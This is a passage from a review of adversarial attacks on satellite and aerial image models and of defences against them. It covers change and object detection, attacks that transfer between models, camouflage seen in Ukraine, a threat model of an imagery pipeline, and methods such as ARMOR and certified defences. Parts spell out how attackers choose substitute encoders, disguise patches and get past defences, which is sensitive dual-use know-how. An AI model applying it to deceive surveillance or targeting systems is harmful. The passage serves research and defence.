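On average, altering the earlier image did slightly more damage than altering the later one in all six models, but not on every dataset. For CPGNet on SECOND, altering the later image cut the score by 80%, compared with 68% for the earlier one. For EGMSNet on LandsatSCD, altering the later image cut the score by 35%, compared with 53% for the earlier one. An agency can't rely on a secure archive for protection, because an attacker can get most of the effect by altering only the later image.

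Altering both images did less than twice the damage of altering one, but this is weak evidence about whether the effects add up. Altering one image already caused relative falls of more than 50%, and a relative fall can't exceed 100%, so twice the damage was impossible. An attacker who alters both images can also change twice as many pixel values, since each image has its own full perturbation budget.

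In another experiment, the attacker could alter both images, but the attack's loss function included only one date's final map. That map's score fell by 89% to 96%, and the other map's score fell by 42% to 71%, so errors spread even to a map the attack did not target. The loss function had no term to keep the other map intact. An attacker who added one might be able to falsify one date's map and leave the other looking normal.

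### Would ordinary disturbances do the same?

Random noise and one-pixel shifts barely affected these models, lowering the semantic-change score by at most 0.05% and 3.2% on average, respectively. But the noise was a very weak control because about 68% of its values were smaller than half a brightness level, and saving the image with whole-number brightness values would erase them. Noise that randomly added or subtracted two levels everywhere would be a better comparison with the attack.

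The shifts could misalign the two images by up to two pixels, but left them aligned in one case out of nine. On LandsatSCD, the shifts lowered the score by 4% to 8%. Two pixels span 60 metres on the ground in that dataset, compared with 20 centimetres in Hi-UCD. Both disturbances are mild, so their small effect doesn't show that these models are robust to poor images.

How far the semantic-change score falls also depends on the attack. Single-step FGSM cut it by 47% to 60%. An attack adapted from Carlini and Wagner, which tries to score the likeliest wrong class above the correct one, cut it by 67% to 76%. Iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, cut it by 86% to 91% and was slightly stronger than PGD on average for every model. Ten steps may have been too few for PGD to recover from a poor starting point, so the main results probably slightly understate the worst case.

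### Do the attacks transfer to other models?

Yu and colleagues found that perturbations made for one model had very little effect on the others. Averaged over all 30 pairs of different models, they lowered the semantic-change score by 4.4%, compared with 88.1% on the model they were made for. The largest average drop for any pair was 26.6%, when images made on CPGNet were used to attack BGSNet. Images made on BGSNet lowered CPGNet's score by an average of 12.8%.

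CPGNet and BGSNet use the same type of encoder, PVTv2-B2. They also share a lead author, so other parts of their designs may be similar. Attacks transferred between the two state-space models at 10% to 12%, and between the two convolutional models at about 1%. Transfer was much stronger than average on SECOND, where the attack images made on CPGNet reduced BGSNet's score by 53.3%. As with detectors, an attacker who guesses the encoder correctly may do far better than the average.

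The low average doesn't prove that keeping a model's parameters secret makes it safe. The experiment used plain PGD with a small budget, and PGD fits its perturbations closely to the model it runs on. Researchers had already found this in single-image segmentation models. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports that FGSM and PGD attacks transfer poorly between such models, and that attacking several models at once improves transfer. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) found that running an attack for many more steps can also improve transfer, as long as the perturbation doesn't become too specific to its source model.

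*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) computes the gradient on copies of the image that are blacked out except for random rectangles. Each round uses several different sets of rectangles, so the perturbation depends less on how one particular model processes the whole scene. On everyday photographs, the target model had a mean IoU (the IoU averaged over all classes) of 75.6%. PGD images made on another model lowered it by 37.9 points, and SegTrans images lowered it by 62.6 points.

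The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since some of its gain may come from making larger pixel changes. Both attacks could change a pixel value by up to eight levels, but the image-quality figures in *SegTrans* imply a typical change of about 7.6 levels for the new method and 3.3 for PGD. The eight-level limit was also four times the limit in the change-detection study, which may partly explain why even plain PGD transferred so much better. Nobody seems to have tried such methods on change detectors.

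An attacker who can send images to the target can also build a substitute model from the target's answers on part of its training or validation data, as *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes. Other attacks need only the target's final labels and no substitute. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to explore these attacks for segmentation.

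*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer label-only attack, which trains a small program to choose which pixels to alter, one land-cover or object class at a time, and checks the target's label map after each attempt. On street scenes, the attack cut the mean IoU of the PSPNet model from 79.3% to 5.7% by changing 3.5% of the pixels, using about 920 queries per image. The mean IoU of SETR, a transformer, fell less, from 78.0% to 48.1%. The altered pixels take extreme colours, so a person could see them, unlike a change of two brightness levels. A change-detection service that returns its maps to users would give an attacker the same kind of feedback, but the number of queries could be quite different because the attacker would have two images to search instead of one.

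## What would an attack on a working system require?

To fool a working system, an attacker needs access to the scene, the image file or the archive, and has to know or guess enough about the model. The attack also has to keep working in later images and get past human checks. Most experiments assume this access and knowledge, and test only single images. Armies have used paint and decoys that may confuse computer vision, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of an optimised pattern being used against satellite analysis.

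### From the airfield to the analyst

Suppose an agency watches an airfield by satellite. The sensor records the scene, and the satellite sends the raw data to a ground station. Software corrects the brightness, removes distortions caused by viewing angle and terrain, and cuts the image into tiles for the model. An analyst then reviews some or all of the model's findings. The image also goes into an archive, and a change detector may later compare it with a newer image.

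| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Paint, sheets or decoys on the ground | The site, before the satellite passes |
| Capture | The light or radar signal that reaches the sensor | A strong light source or transmitter in the sensor's view |
| Downlink | The raw data | The ground station, or the radio link and any encryption keys |
| Correction and tiling | The image or the software's settings | The image supplier's or the agency's computers |
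| Archive | Earlier images | Permission to overwrite stored files |
| Results | The list of detections or the change map | The agency's computers |

A faint perturbation works best if the attacker adds it to the finished tiles, because no later processing can weaken it. But an attacker with that much access to the agency's computers could probably delete the aircraft from the results instead. Perturbations make more sense for someone who can alter the images but not the results, such as an employee of the image supplier. That attacker may not know how the agency will resample and tile the image.

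Attackers could also paint out the aircraft. Realistic edits have become easy to make. In July 2026, Google Earth introduced a tool that generates fake satellite scenes from a typed description, and withdrew it a day later after a backlash. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo made with the tool, next to a real one. Such an edit can fool people as well as models, while a faint perturbation leaves the aircraft visible to any analyst who opens the image. The perturbation's one advantage is that the image still matches other pictures of the airfield.

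A physical attacker doesn't need computer access, and people who want to hide their own aircraft already control the site. Faking a new building on someone else's land is much riskier.

### How much must the attacker know about the model?

If a system's owner uses a published model unchanged, anyone can download the model and run a white-box attack. Many owners instead take a public encoder and train new output layers on their own images. An attacker can't see the finished model, but can use the public encoder as a stand-in for it.

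The 2025 paper *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* tests attacks on scene classifiers when the attacker has no access to the target network. The researchers took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layers on aerial scenes. They then computed perturbations on the original public networks, without using any aerial images.

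The attack pushes the output φ of one unit in the network towards an abnormally high value t. It trains a single perturbation δ to minimise the average, over many photographs x, of

(t − φ(x + δ))².

One unit in ResNet50 had an average output of 0.25 on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The researchers set the target output t to 2.2, ten standard deviations above the average. The retrained output layers rely on the same unit, so an extreme value there disturbs them too. The retrained network's accuracy fell to 5% with this target, compared with 86% when t was set to the unit's normal average.

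A stronger version of the attack drives 12 related units at once. The table gives its results on UCM, a set of aerial scenes.

| Hidden classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked through its own public network (%) | Attacked through a different public network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93 | 11 | 33–58 |
| ResNet50 | 94 | 14 | 39–64 |
| VGG11 | 91 | 28 | 33–46 |
| VGG19 | 91 | 17 | 35–66 |
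| EfficientNet B0 | 90 | – | 41–67 |
| MobileNet V3 | 94 | – | 59–73 |

An attacker who guesses the right public network can therefore do a lot of damage without knowing the task, and a wrong guess still has some effect. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The perturbation could change pixel values by up to 16 levels out of 255, eight times the limit in the semantic change study, and the owner had left most of the network unchanged. Retraining the whole encoder would move it further from the public version and might weaken the attack, although *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) presents its attack as one that persists after such retraining. That attack also has a harder goal, since it succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose.

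Studies of other public encoders also suggest that guessing the encoder correctly matters more than guessing the task. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that perturbations computed without knowledge of the task worked nearly as well as those designed for it. They rarely transferred between encoders, though transfer was more likely between large and small models pre-trained with the same method. This fits the low average transfer that Yu and colleagues measured between change detectors.

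*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) used the encoder of SAM, a public model that outlines objects, to attack other models built on it. The tests included one set of satellite images. Attacks made using the encoder alone transferred better to the other models than attacks made using all of SAM, probably because the latter were also fitted to parts of SAM that the other models don't share.

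Remote-sensing foundation models may be the closest stand-ins for a hidden overhead detector, because their encoders were trained on satellite and aerial images. *GeoThreat* (2026) develops transferable attacks on vision-language models that describe such images. Nobody seems to have used a public remote-sensing encoder to attack a hidden object detector or change detector, so the 2025 figures show only that the approach can work on a simpler task.

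### Does the attack survive the next pass?

An aircraft that stays at the airfield for weeks has to stay hidden in every image. Suppose a pattern hides it on 80% of passes, and each pass is independent. The chance that it stays hidden on five passes in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the agency reduces false alarms by ignoring aircraft that the detector finds only once in five passes, the attacker's chance of success rises to 74%.

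In practice, an attack's results are correlated from one pass to the next, because the pattern, the detector and the site stay the same. A pattern might work on every clear summer day and then fail for weeks under snow.

The 2018 experiment by Czaja and colleagues, which used digital patches on repeated satellite images, comes closest to testing whether a patch works on every pass over the same place. But its success rates are shares of images, so they don't show how often a patch did so. The average scores from Du and colleagues' tests on real cars have a similar limit, because a low average can still include a few frames in which the detector finds the car.

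The difficulty of attacking a change detector also depends on which earlier images the agency uses for comparison. If it compares each image only with the previous one, a pattern on the roof of a new hangar may need to fool the detector only once, because after that both images will show the same patterned roof. If the agency also compares new images with images from before the hangar was built, the pattern has to fool the detector every time.

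If a digital attacker alters the June file but not the December one, the hangar may show up as new in December. No one seems to have published an attack on change detectors over a series of dates.

### What would a second sensor or an analyst notice?

If the agency also uses radar, the attacker has to prepare a second deception that agrees with the printed pattern. Analysts already use radar images to check what happened on the ground. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that Ukrainian drones destroyed an estimated 11 Russian strategic bombers on 1 June 2025. Janes, a defence intelligence company, reported that a radar satellite image from 3 June showed four destroyed Tu-95MS bombers and a destroyed transport aircraft. A second sensor can therefore be useful, but this case didn't test one against an adversarial pattern, and nobody seems to have attacked a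 system that combines optical and radar detections.

Human review helps more against false objects than against hidden ones. An analyst who opens every detection will probably notice that a supposed aircraft is a coloured sheet, but one who looks only at what the model flags will never see a hidden aircraft. Random checks help a little. Someone who inspects a random 2% of the unflagged tiles each day has a 45% chance of opening the tile with the hidden aircraft at least once in 30 days, if the aircraft doesn't move.

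Software can also look for the patches themselves. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten published patches onto satellite images at random sizes and positions and trained a detector to find them. Its F-score was 0.999 on 1,029 test images. The test used the same ten designs as the training, so it doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a new one. No published experiment seems to measure how often human analysts catch an attack on overhead images.

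### What has happened outside experiments?

The best-documented cases come from the war in Ukraine. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. Their purpose is less certain. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* inferred from the timing that they were meant to confuse missile guidance, because Ukraine had just announced a version of its Neptune missile that could hit targets on land. Others suggested the tyres gave some physical protection against drones.

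In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats this as confirmation of the missile theory. But the remark is about computer vision in general, and it doesn't establish what Russia intended or whether the tyres ever misled a missile.

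Satellite images of Engels also show bomber outlines painted on the tarmac. The War Zone suggests that these too may be meant to fool missile seekers, but notes that a flat shape is less convincing from a shallow angle than from directly above. The outlines might equally be meant to fool people who study satellite images.

Pictures of decoys can be fake. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) says that a viral post from that year about aircraft outlines painted as decoys used an AI-generated picture.

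In June 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes and swirling patterns. Newdick (2026) infers in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the paint is meant to stop drones from recognising the trucks, but says its effect is unknown. The paint may not affect infrared cameras, and the stripes make the trucks easier for people to spot. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology platform, said that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage", which supports the view that the paint is deliberate but doesn't show that it works.

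Paint like this can confuse a model without any optimisation because, according to Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, striped vehicles no longer look like the images the model learned from. But the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports that a particular design would have only "a brief shelf life", because the owner could retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. An optimised pattern has the same weakness if the owner collects examples of it. It can also stop working when the owner replaces the model for unrelated reasons.

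Other decoys target radar. Russia sends unarmed drones alongside armed ones, and the unarmed drones carry a lens that makes their radar echo look like an attack drone's. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should design deception for automated classifiers as well as for commanders, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

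None of these reports describes a pattern that someone optimised against a known model, and the trucks and tyres seem meant to counter drones or missiles rather than satellite analysis. The lack of confirmed cases is hard to interpret because armies keep such work secret and a successful attack might go unnoticed. But paint and tyres are cheap and require no knowledge of the model, and the failed desert test by Hartnett and colleagues is another reason to doubt that optimised patterns are worth the effort.

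### What do a miss and a false alarm cost?

Suppose a rescue service uses a model to find collapsed buildings after an earthquake. A missed building may leave people without help, while a false alarm wastes a team's time. If p is the probability that a building has collapsed, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, it makes sense to send a team when

p > F / (F + M).

If the scores are accurate probabilities and a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a building as collapsed is 1/21, or about 5%. An attack that lowers a collapsed building's score from 0.9 to 0.2 would then fail to hide it. But a low threshold makes it easier to create false alarms, and these do serious harm if they send the last available team to an intact building.

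If a detector misses a bomber at a military airfield, there could be less warning of an attack. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Ordering another satellite image is cheap, but firing at a painted outline wastes a missile, and a strike on a misidentified civilian aircraft could kill people. Responding to a decoy can also cost far more than the decoy itself. In air defence, Maurin puts the price of a Russian decoy drone below $10,000 and that of a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

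An army may therefore use a low threshold for taking another look and a high one for striking. If it considers a mistaken strike four times as bad as a missed bomber, the threshold for striking is 0.8. A pattern that lowers the bomber's score from 0.9 to 0.7 could then prevent the strike, even though the detector still finds the bomber.

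## Which defences work, and against which attackers?

Several defences restore much of a detector's accuracy when the attacker doesn't know about them, but few work against an attacker who knows about the defence and optimises against the defended model. ARMOR, probably the best-tested defence for overhead images, did fairly well against both kinds of attacker, though it was tested only on cars seen by a fixed camera or a drone. Nobody seems to have published a tested defence for change detection.

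### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the current model at every training step, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

average over images of [max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε].

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the rest is ordinary training.

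*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks on everyday photographs. The attacker knew everything about the detector, could change pixel values by up to 8 levels, and ran 20 steps of PGD. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Clean (%) | Attack on the class term (%) | Attack on the box term (%) |
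|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The robust backbone had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, which helps because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are usually small. But even with this backbone, the detector scored 11 points lower on clean images, and the attack on the class term still removed more than half of the remaining score.

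*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) describes an earlier defence that seemed to avoid most of the loss of accuracy on clean images. It includes a small network that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. Its reported AP50 under the class attack was 41.5%. Li and colleagues tested the released model with the same perturbation limit of 8 levels, but reduced PGD's step size from 8 levels to 2. AP50 fell to 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% of the same detector without any defence. The small network detected only large changes, so an attack that took several small steps could get past it.

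Training against faint perturbations doesn't necessarily prepare a detector for patches, which can change pixels by any amount. Training on optimised patches is slow. *IPG* (2025) points out that a patch can appear in so many positions relative to the objects that it is impractical to generate a new one at every training step.

Adversarial training can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies 36 models and finds that perturbations made on the adversarially trained ones transfer better to other models. The public robust backbones that help a detector's owner may therefore also give an attacker a better substitute model.

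### ARMOR: random patches and black backgrounds

The team behind *ARMOR* tried adversarial fine-tuning on a few hundred aerial images. It was unstable and gave bad results in every setting, so they left out the figures. Their own method doesn't optimise anything against the model during training. It pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars and blacks out everything around them, using only the boxes that ordinary training already requires. It has three phases:

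1. Fine-tune the detector on ordinary images from the site.
2. Continue with images in which everything outside the boxes is black and each car has a random patch at the centre of its box.
3. Continue with a mixture of black-background images and images with their original backgrounds.

The black backgrounds should stop the detector from relying on irrelevant features around a car, and the random patches should teach it to recognise a car when part of its roof is covered. But a detector that sees only black backgrounds in the second phase can learn that anything not black is a car. The third phase corrects this; it raised AP on clean images from 0.64 to 1.00.

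The main test reuses the street scene and the roof-patch method of Du and colleagues. A fixed camera above the street took all 843 images, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The detector was YOLOv3, and the main measure was confidence, defined as the average objectness score of the real cars. The attacker optimised the transfer patch on the undefended detector.

| Model | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
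|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning and earlier defences | 0.91–0.96 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

ARMOR gained at least 0.25 against the transfer patch and 0.32 against the defence-aware one. On clean images, it scored 0.04 lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison may have favoured the earlier defences, which were PAD (which finds and masks patches), SHIELD (which compresses the image) and randomised smoothing (which combines predictions from many noisy copies of the image). For all three, the "defence-aware" patch was optimised on the fine-tuned detector without the added defence. A patch optimised against the complete system might have lowered their scores further.

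ARMOR's own defence-aware score of 0.62 is too optimistic as a worst case. The researchers also tried five variants of the attack, which left confidence between 0.48 and 0.66. The strongest started from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch. A real attacker could try several variants and keep the best, so 0.48 is the better worst-case estimate.

An average also doesn't show how many cars the detector misses. The average of 0.62 has a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores were normally distributed, about 27% of the cars would score below the usual threshold of 0.5. With an average of 0.48, roughly half would.

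Under the defence-aware patch, the fine-tuned detector's confidence was only 0.14, but its average precision (AP) was 0.95, close to ARMOR's 0.97. The detector still scored the cars higher than nearly everything else in the images, so an owner could have recovered many of them by lowering the confidence threshold. Lowering it may work less well elsewhere, because the training and test images showed the same street and the detector had little unfamiliar background to mistake for a car.

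The black backgrounds seem to matter most. Random patches alone raised defence-aware confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the black-background phase raised it to 0.59. According to the paper, ARMOR also produces simpler internal features, with an estimated 1.64 dimensions compared with 1.74 for the undefended model. The evidence for this is weak because the estimates vary by more than 0.5 within each model, and the undefended model had never trained on the street.

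Further tests covered a drone survey of a car park (541 images), a much smaller detector and printed patches:

| Test | Fine-tuned: no patch / transfer / defence-aware | ARMOR: no patch / transfer / defence-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Drone over a car park | 0.94 / 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.73 / 0.71 |
| YOLOv11 nano | 0.66 / 0.55 / – | 0.68 / 0.68 / – |
| Printed patch, street | 0.96 / 0.38 / – | 0.92 / 0.75 / – |
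| Printed patch, moving model cars | 0.95 / 0.23 / – | 0.65 / 0.59 / – |

The drone result is encouraging because the background kept changing and the test included a defence-aware patch. The YOLOv11 result is weaker evidence because the patch came from YOLOv3 and lowered even the fine-tuned model's score by only 0.11, which left little damage for ARMOR to prevent.

In the street, the printed patch did about as much damage as the digital one. But the scores without a patch are identical to those from the digital test, so they probably weren't measured on the street-test cars with their patches removed. The moving-car test used palm-sized models with pull-back motors to create motion blur safely. In that test, ARMOR lowered the score on clean images by 0.30, possibly because it had learned to rely on details of the cars that blur removes. Neither printed test used a defence-aware patch.

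The team also tested ARMOR on patches that lie on the ground around a car. Confidence was 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other defences. But this was a transfer attack with an existing pattern. The team didn't optimise a ground pattern against ARMOR because that would have taken over 600 times as much computation as a roof patch. A detector that has learned to ignore the background may resist such patterns well, but this hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows about the defence.

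### Is the patch itself a giveaway?

A visible patch that hides a car from a vehicle detector may reveal it to a second detector trained to find patches. In Van Etten's first experiment, a patch detector found ten published patches almost perfectly, but it had been trained on the same ten designs. Van Etten then made 24 new patches for vehicles in drone images, trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24.

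The detector's average F-score was 0.75 for the ten patches used in its training and 0.64 for the other 14. Two black-and-white designs among the 14 account for most of the gap, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Without them, the new patches averaged 0.73. Van Etten suggests that the detector missed these two because it was trained on colourful ones.

One of the two was also the most harmful of all 24 patches. It lowered the vehicle detector's F-score from 0.55 to 0.25, while the average patch lowered it to 0.38. So an attacker can still have good options, even though patches are on average 24% easier to detect than vehicles. Also, nobody had optimised these patches to avoid the patch detector. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find, so the attacker does face a trade-off.

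Attackers have responded with patterns that look natural. Yan and colleagues surround the target with a pattern, optimised using a loss that rewards matching both the style of the nearby ground and the background's overall look. They report good results in digital and physical tests. But they aim to avoid people's attention, and a patch detector may still flag a pattern that looks like grass to a person.

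### Does removing the patch bring the object back?

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, testing 11 defences with 94 patches and 94,000 images. Most of the defences try to find the patch and then cover or repair that part of the image. The targets were people in ground-level photographs, so the percentages don't apply to overhead images.

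Without a defence, the patches left an average AP of 31% across 11 detectors. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76%, while the weakest of the nine defences in this part of the test reached 56%. The defences also differed in speed. PAD took about 30 seconds per image. A satellite scene 20,000 pixels on each side makes 625 overlapping tiles of 1,024 pixels, so PAD would take more than five hours to process it.

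The benchmark also tested the natural-looking patches GNAP and DM-NAP. The table gives the AP for detecting people, and "Thys" refers to the patch by Thys and colleagues.

| Patch | No defence (%) | NAPGuard (%) | NutNet (%) | PAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 72.8 |
| Thys | 33.9 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
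| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

The defences recovered much less accuracy against natural-looking patches, but those patches had reduced it much less to begin with. Even with a defence in place, conspicuous patches usually did at least as much damage as natural-looking ones. The exception is NAPGuard, under which the natural-looking DM-NAP left a lower AP than the conspicuous T-SEA. A natural look seems to offer little to an attacker who only needs to fool the software. It matters more if people also look at the image.

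Zheng and colleagues think natural-looking patches evade defences because they differ from the patches the defences were trained on, rather than because they lack fine, high-contrast detail, as earlier work assumed. Retraining three defences on the new collection raised AP by 15 points on average. Gains on patch designs absent from the retraining data varied widely. On one such design, SAC improved from 4% to 71%, but Adyolo only from 18% to 22%.

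The defences that were better at finding patches weren't always better at stopping attacks. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet prevented more of the attacks. Large patches were easier to find than small ones, but the object detectors did worse on images with large patches after the defences had treated them, perhaps because more of the person was missing.

Masking a patch could be a serious problem for small objects seen from above, because a car whose roof patch is filled with black still has a black rectangle on its roof. In the digital test by Woo and Lee, even a random roof pattern lowered mAP sharply, though a plain black rectangle might do less harm. In the street test in *ARMOR*, for example, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had masked.

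Defence-aware attacks got past many of the defences in the benchmark. An attacker can defeat LGS, which smooths areas with abrupt changes, by making the patch smoother. SAC, which uses a network to outline patches, was also easy to bypass. PAD resisted these attacks well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through its large segmentation model. This kind of protection is fragile because a defence can look strong until someone adjusts the attack, as the 2022 detector's failure against smaller PGD steps shows.

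Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres. Defences that did well against digital patches mostly did well against the printed ones. PAD was the main exception, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. A version of PAD for overhead images might also mistakenly remove brightly painted roofs or helipad markings.

### Cleaning an image that contains an adversarial cloud

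Sun, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, developed an attack and a defence together. Their target model marks the pixels of the most prominent objects in an overhead image instead of drawing boxes. The attack adds a realistic cloud according to

x′ = x ⊙ E ⊙ (1 − M) + M,

where x is the clean image, M is the cloud's thickness at each pixel and E adjusts the brightness. The attack starts from an ordinary artificial cloud and changes M by at most 0.03 and E by at most 0.06, over ten rounds. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 and the cloud a thickness of 0.20. The ordinary cloud raises the brightness to 0.60. If the attack raises M to 0.23 and E from 1 to 1.06, the result is 0.64. A second network, trained to tell ordinary clouds from adversarial ones, penalises changes that look artificial.

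The defence, DefenseNet, tries to restore the clean image from the cloudy one before passing it to the target model, so the owner doesn't have to retrain that model. DefenseNet is trained on adversarial clouds with and without added random noise, which should help it with unfamiliar attacks. The table gives F-scores for the model that the attacks targeted. DefenseNet-FFA is a version built on an existing haze-removal network, and VMI-FGSM is an iterative attack designed to transfer well to other models.

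| Image | No defence | JPEG compression | DefenseNet | DefenseNet-FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cloud with PGD | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cloud with VMI-FGSM | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

(Without any cloud or defence, the model scored 0.90.)

Both versions of DefenseNet undid nearly all the damage from the adversarial cloud, and the haze-removal version did so without lowering the score on images with ordinary clouds. They helped much less against VMI-FGSM, which was not used in training. JPEG compression alone recovered a large part of the score against the adversarial cloud and PGD, but little against VMI-FGSM. In ARMOR's street test, SHIELD, which also uses JPEG compression, did little against the optimised roof patches because they are too smooth for compression to remove.

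Sun and colleagues use "white-box" to describe a test in which their defence, DefenseNet, had trained on the same adversarial cloud attack it faced. The attacker optimised the cloud against the target model alone. Since DefenseNet is an ordinary neural network, an attacker who knew about it could compute gradients through both networks. The results therefore show protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about DefenseNet's cleaning step.

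The adversarial cloud is also mostly a white-box threat. Three other models scored only 7 to 9 points lower with it than with an ordinary cloud.

### Guarantees against every patch of a given size

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a certified object in a particular image, even if the attacker knows the defence completely.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) uses masks to stop a patch from hiding an object. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blacks out the part on one side of a line, runs the detector on what remains, and repeats this for every line and side. Some of these masks cover the whole patch, wherever it is. If the detector still finds the object when the patch is covered, the patch can't hide it. A final step removes duplicate boxes without discarding the protected ones.

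The method needs enough of the object to remain visible, which is difficult for a small car with a patch on its roof. Zheng and colleagues used 30 vertical lines, which puts a line about every 13 pixels in an image 416 pixels wide. At 5 cm per pixel, a car pointing across the image is 90 pixels long, and the roof patch of Du and colleagues covers the middle 24. A mask that covers the patch leaves 20 to 33 pixels of the car visible. At 30 cm per pixel, fewer than 6 pixels remain beyond the patch, and the mask may cover those too. An airliner 200 pixels long with a 40-pixel patch would still show at least 67 pixels, so certification seems more practical for large targets.

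ObjectSeeker also recovers less accuracy than some defences that offer no guarantee. Against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, it raised AP from 32% to 69%, while NutNet and PAD reached about 87%. The number of masks it needs grows very quickly if it has to allow for several patches. Li and colleagues note that certified detectors work against changes spread across the whole image only when those changes are tiny.

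A guaranteed warning is weaker than a guaranteed correct answer, but it may suit image analysts better. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes HiCert, which guarantees a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified image. An image that triggers a warning could then go to an analyst. HiCert compares a model's predictions on masked copies of the image. Unlike earlier methods of this type, it can certify some images that the model mislabels or whose masked copies receive different labels. But it certifies labels, and an overhead detector would need a version that covers every object in a crowded scene.

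### What would a defence for change detection have to show?

Yu and colleagues tested attacks on semantic change detection but no defences. The same three researchers had earlier used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean attacked images for scene classification and land-cover mapping. Using such a method for change detection carries an extra risk, because if it cleans the earlier and later images slightly differently, the detector may report the difference as a change on the ground.

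Defences designed for video can't be applied directly to pairs of satellite images. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes a defence for car cameras that relies on the road scene changing little in half a second. If a new frame is inconsistent with earlier ones, the defence finds the area responsible and replaces it with a neutral colour. Two satellite images may be taken six months apart, and a new hangar would be inconsistent with the earlier image just as a patch would. If a defence removed every such area, it would also remove the changes that change detection is meant to find.

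Checks could instead compare outputs that ought to agree. For example, they could flag pixels that a semantic model marks as changed but assigns the same land cover on both dates. Such contradictions also occur in clean images, so designers would have to show that they become clearly more common under attack. The check would also have to withstand an attacker who adds a penalty for contradictions to the loss, and it would miss wrong but consistent outputs.

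Another check could use images that appear in two comparisons. If an agency compares January with June, then June with December, the model maps the land cover in the June image twice, and the two maps should mostly agree. Yu and colleagues found that altering one image also damaged the map for the unaltered date, so an altered December image might make the second June map differ from the first. But if the attacker alters the June image before either comparison, both June maps could be wrong in the same way.

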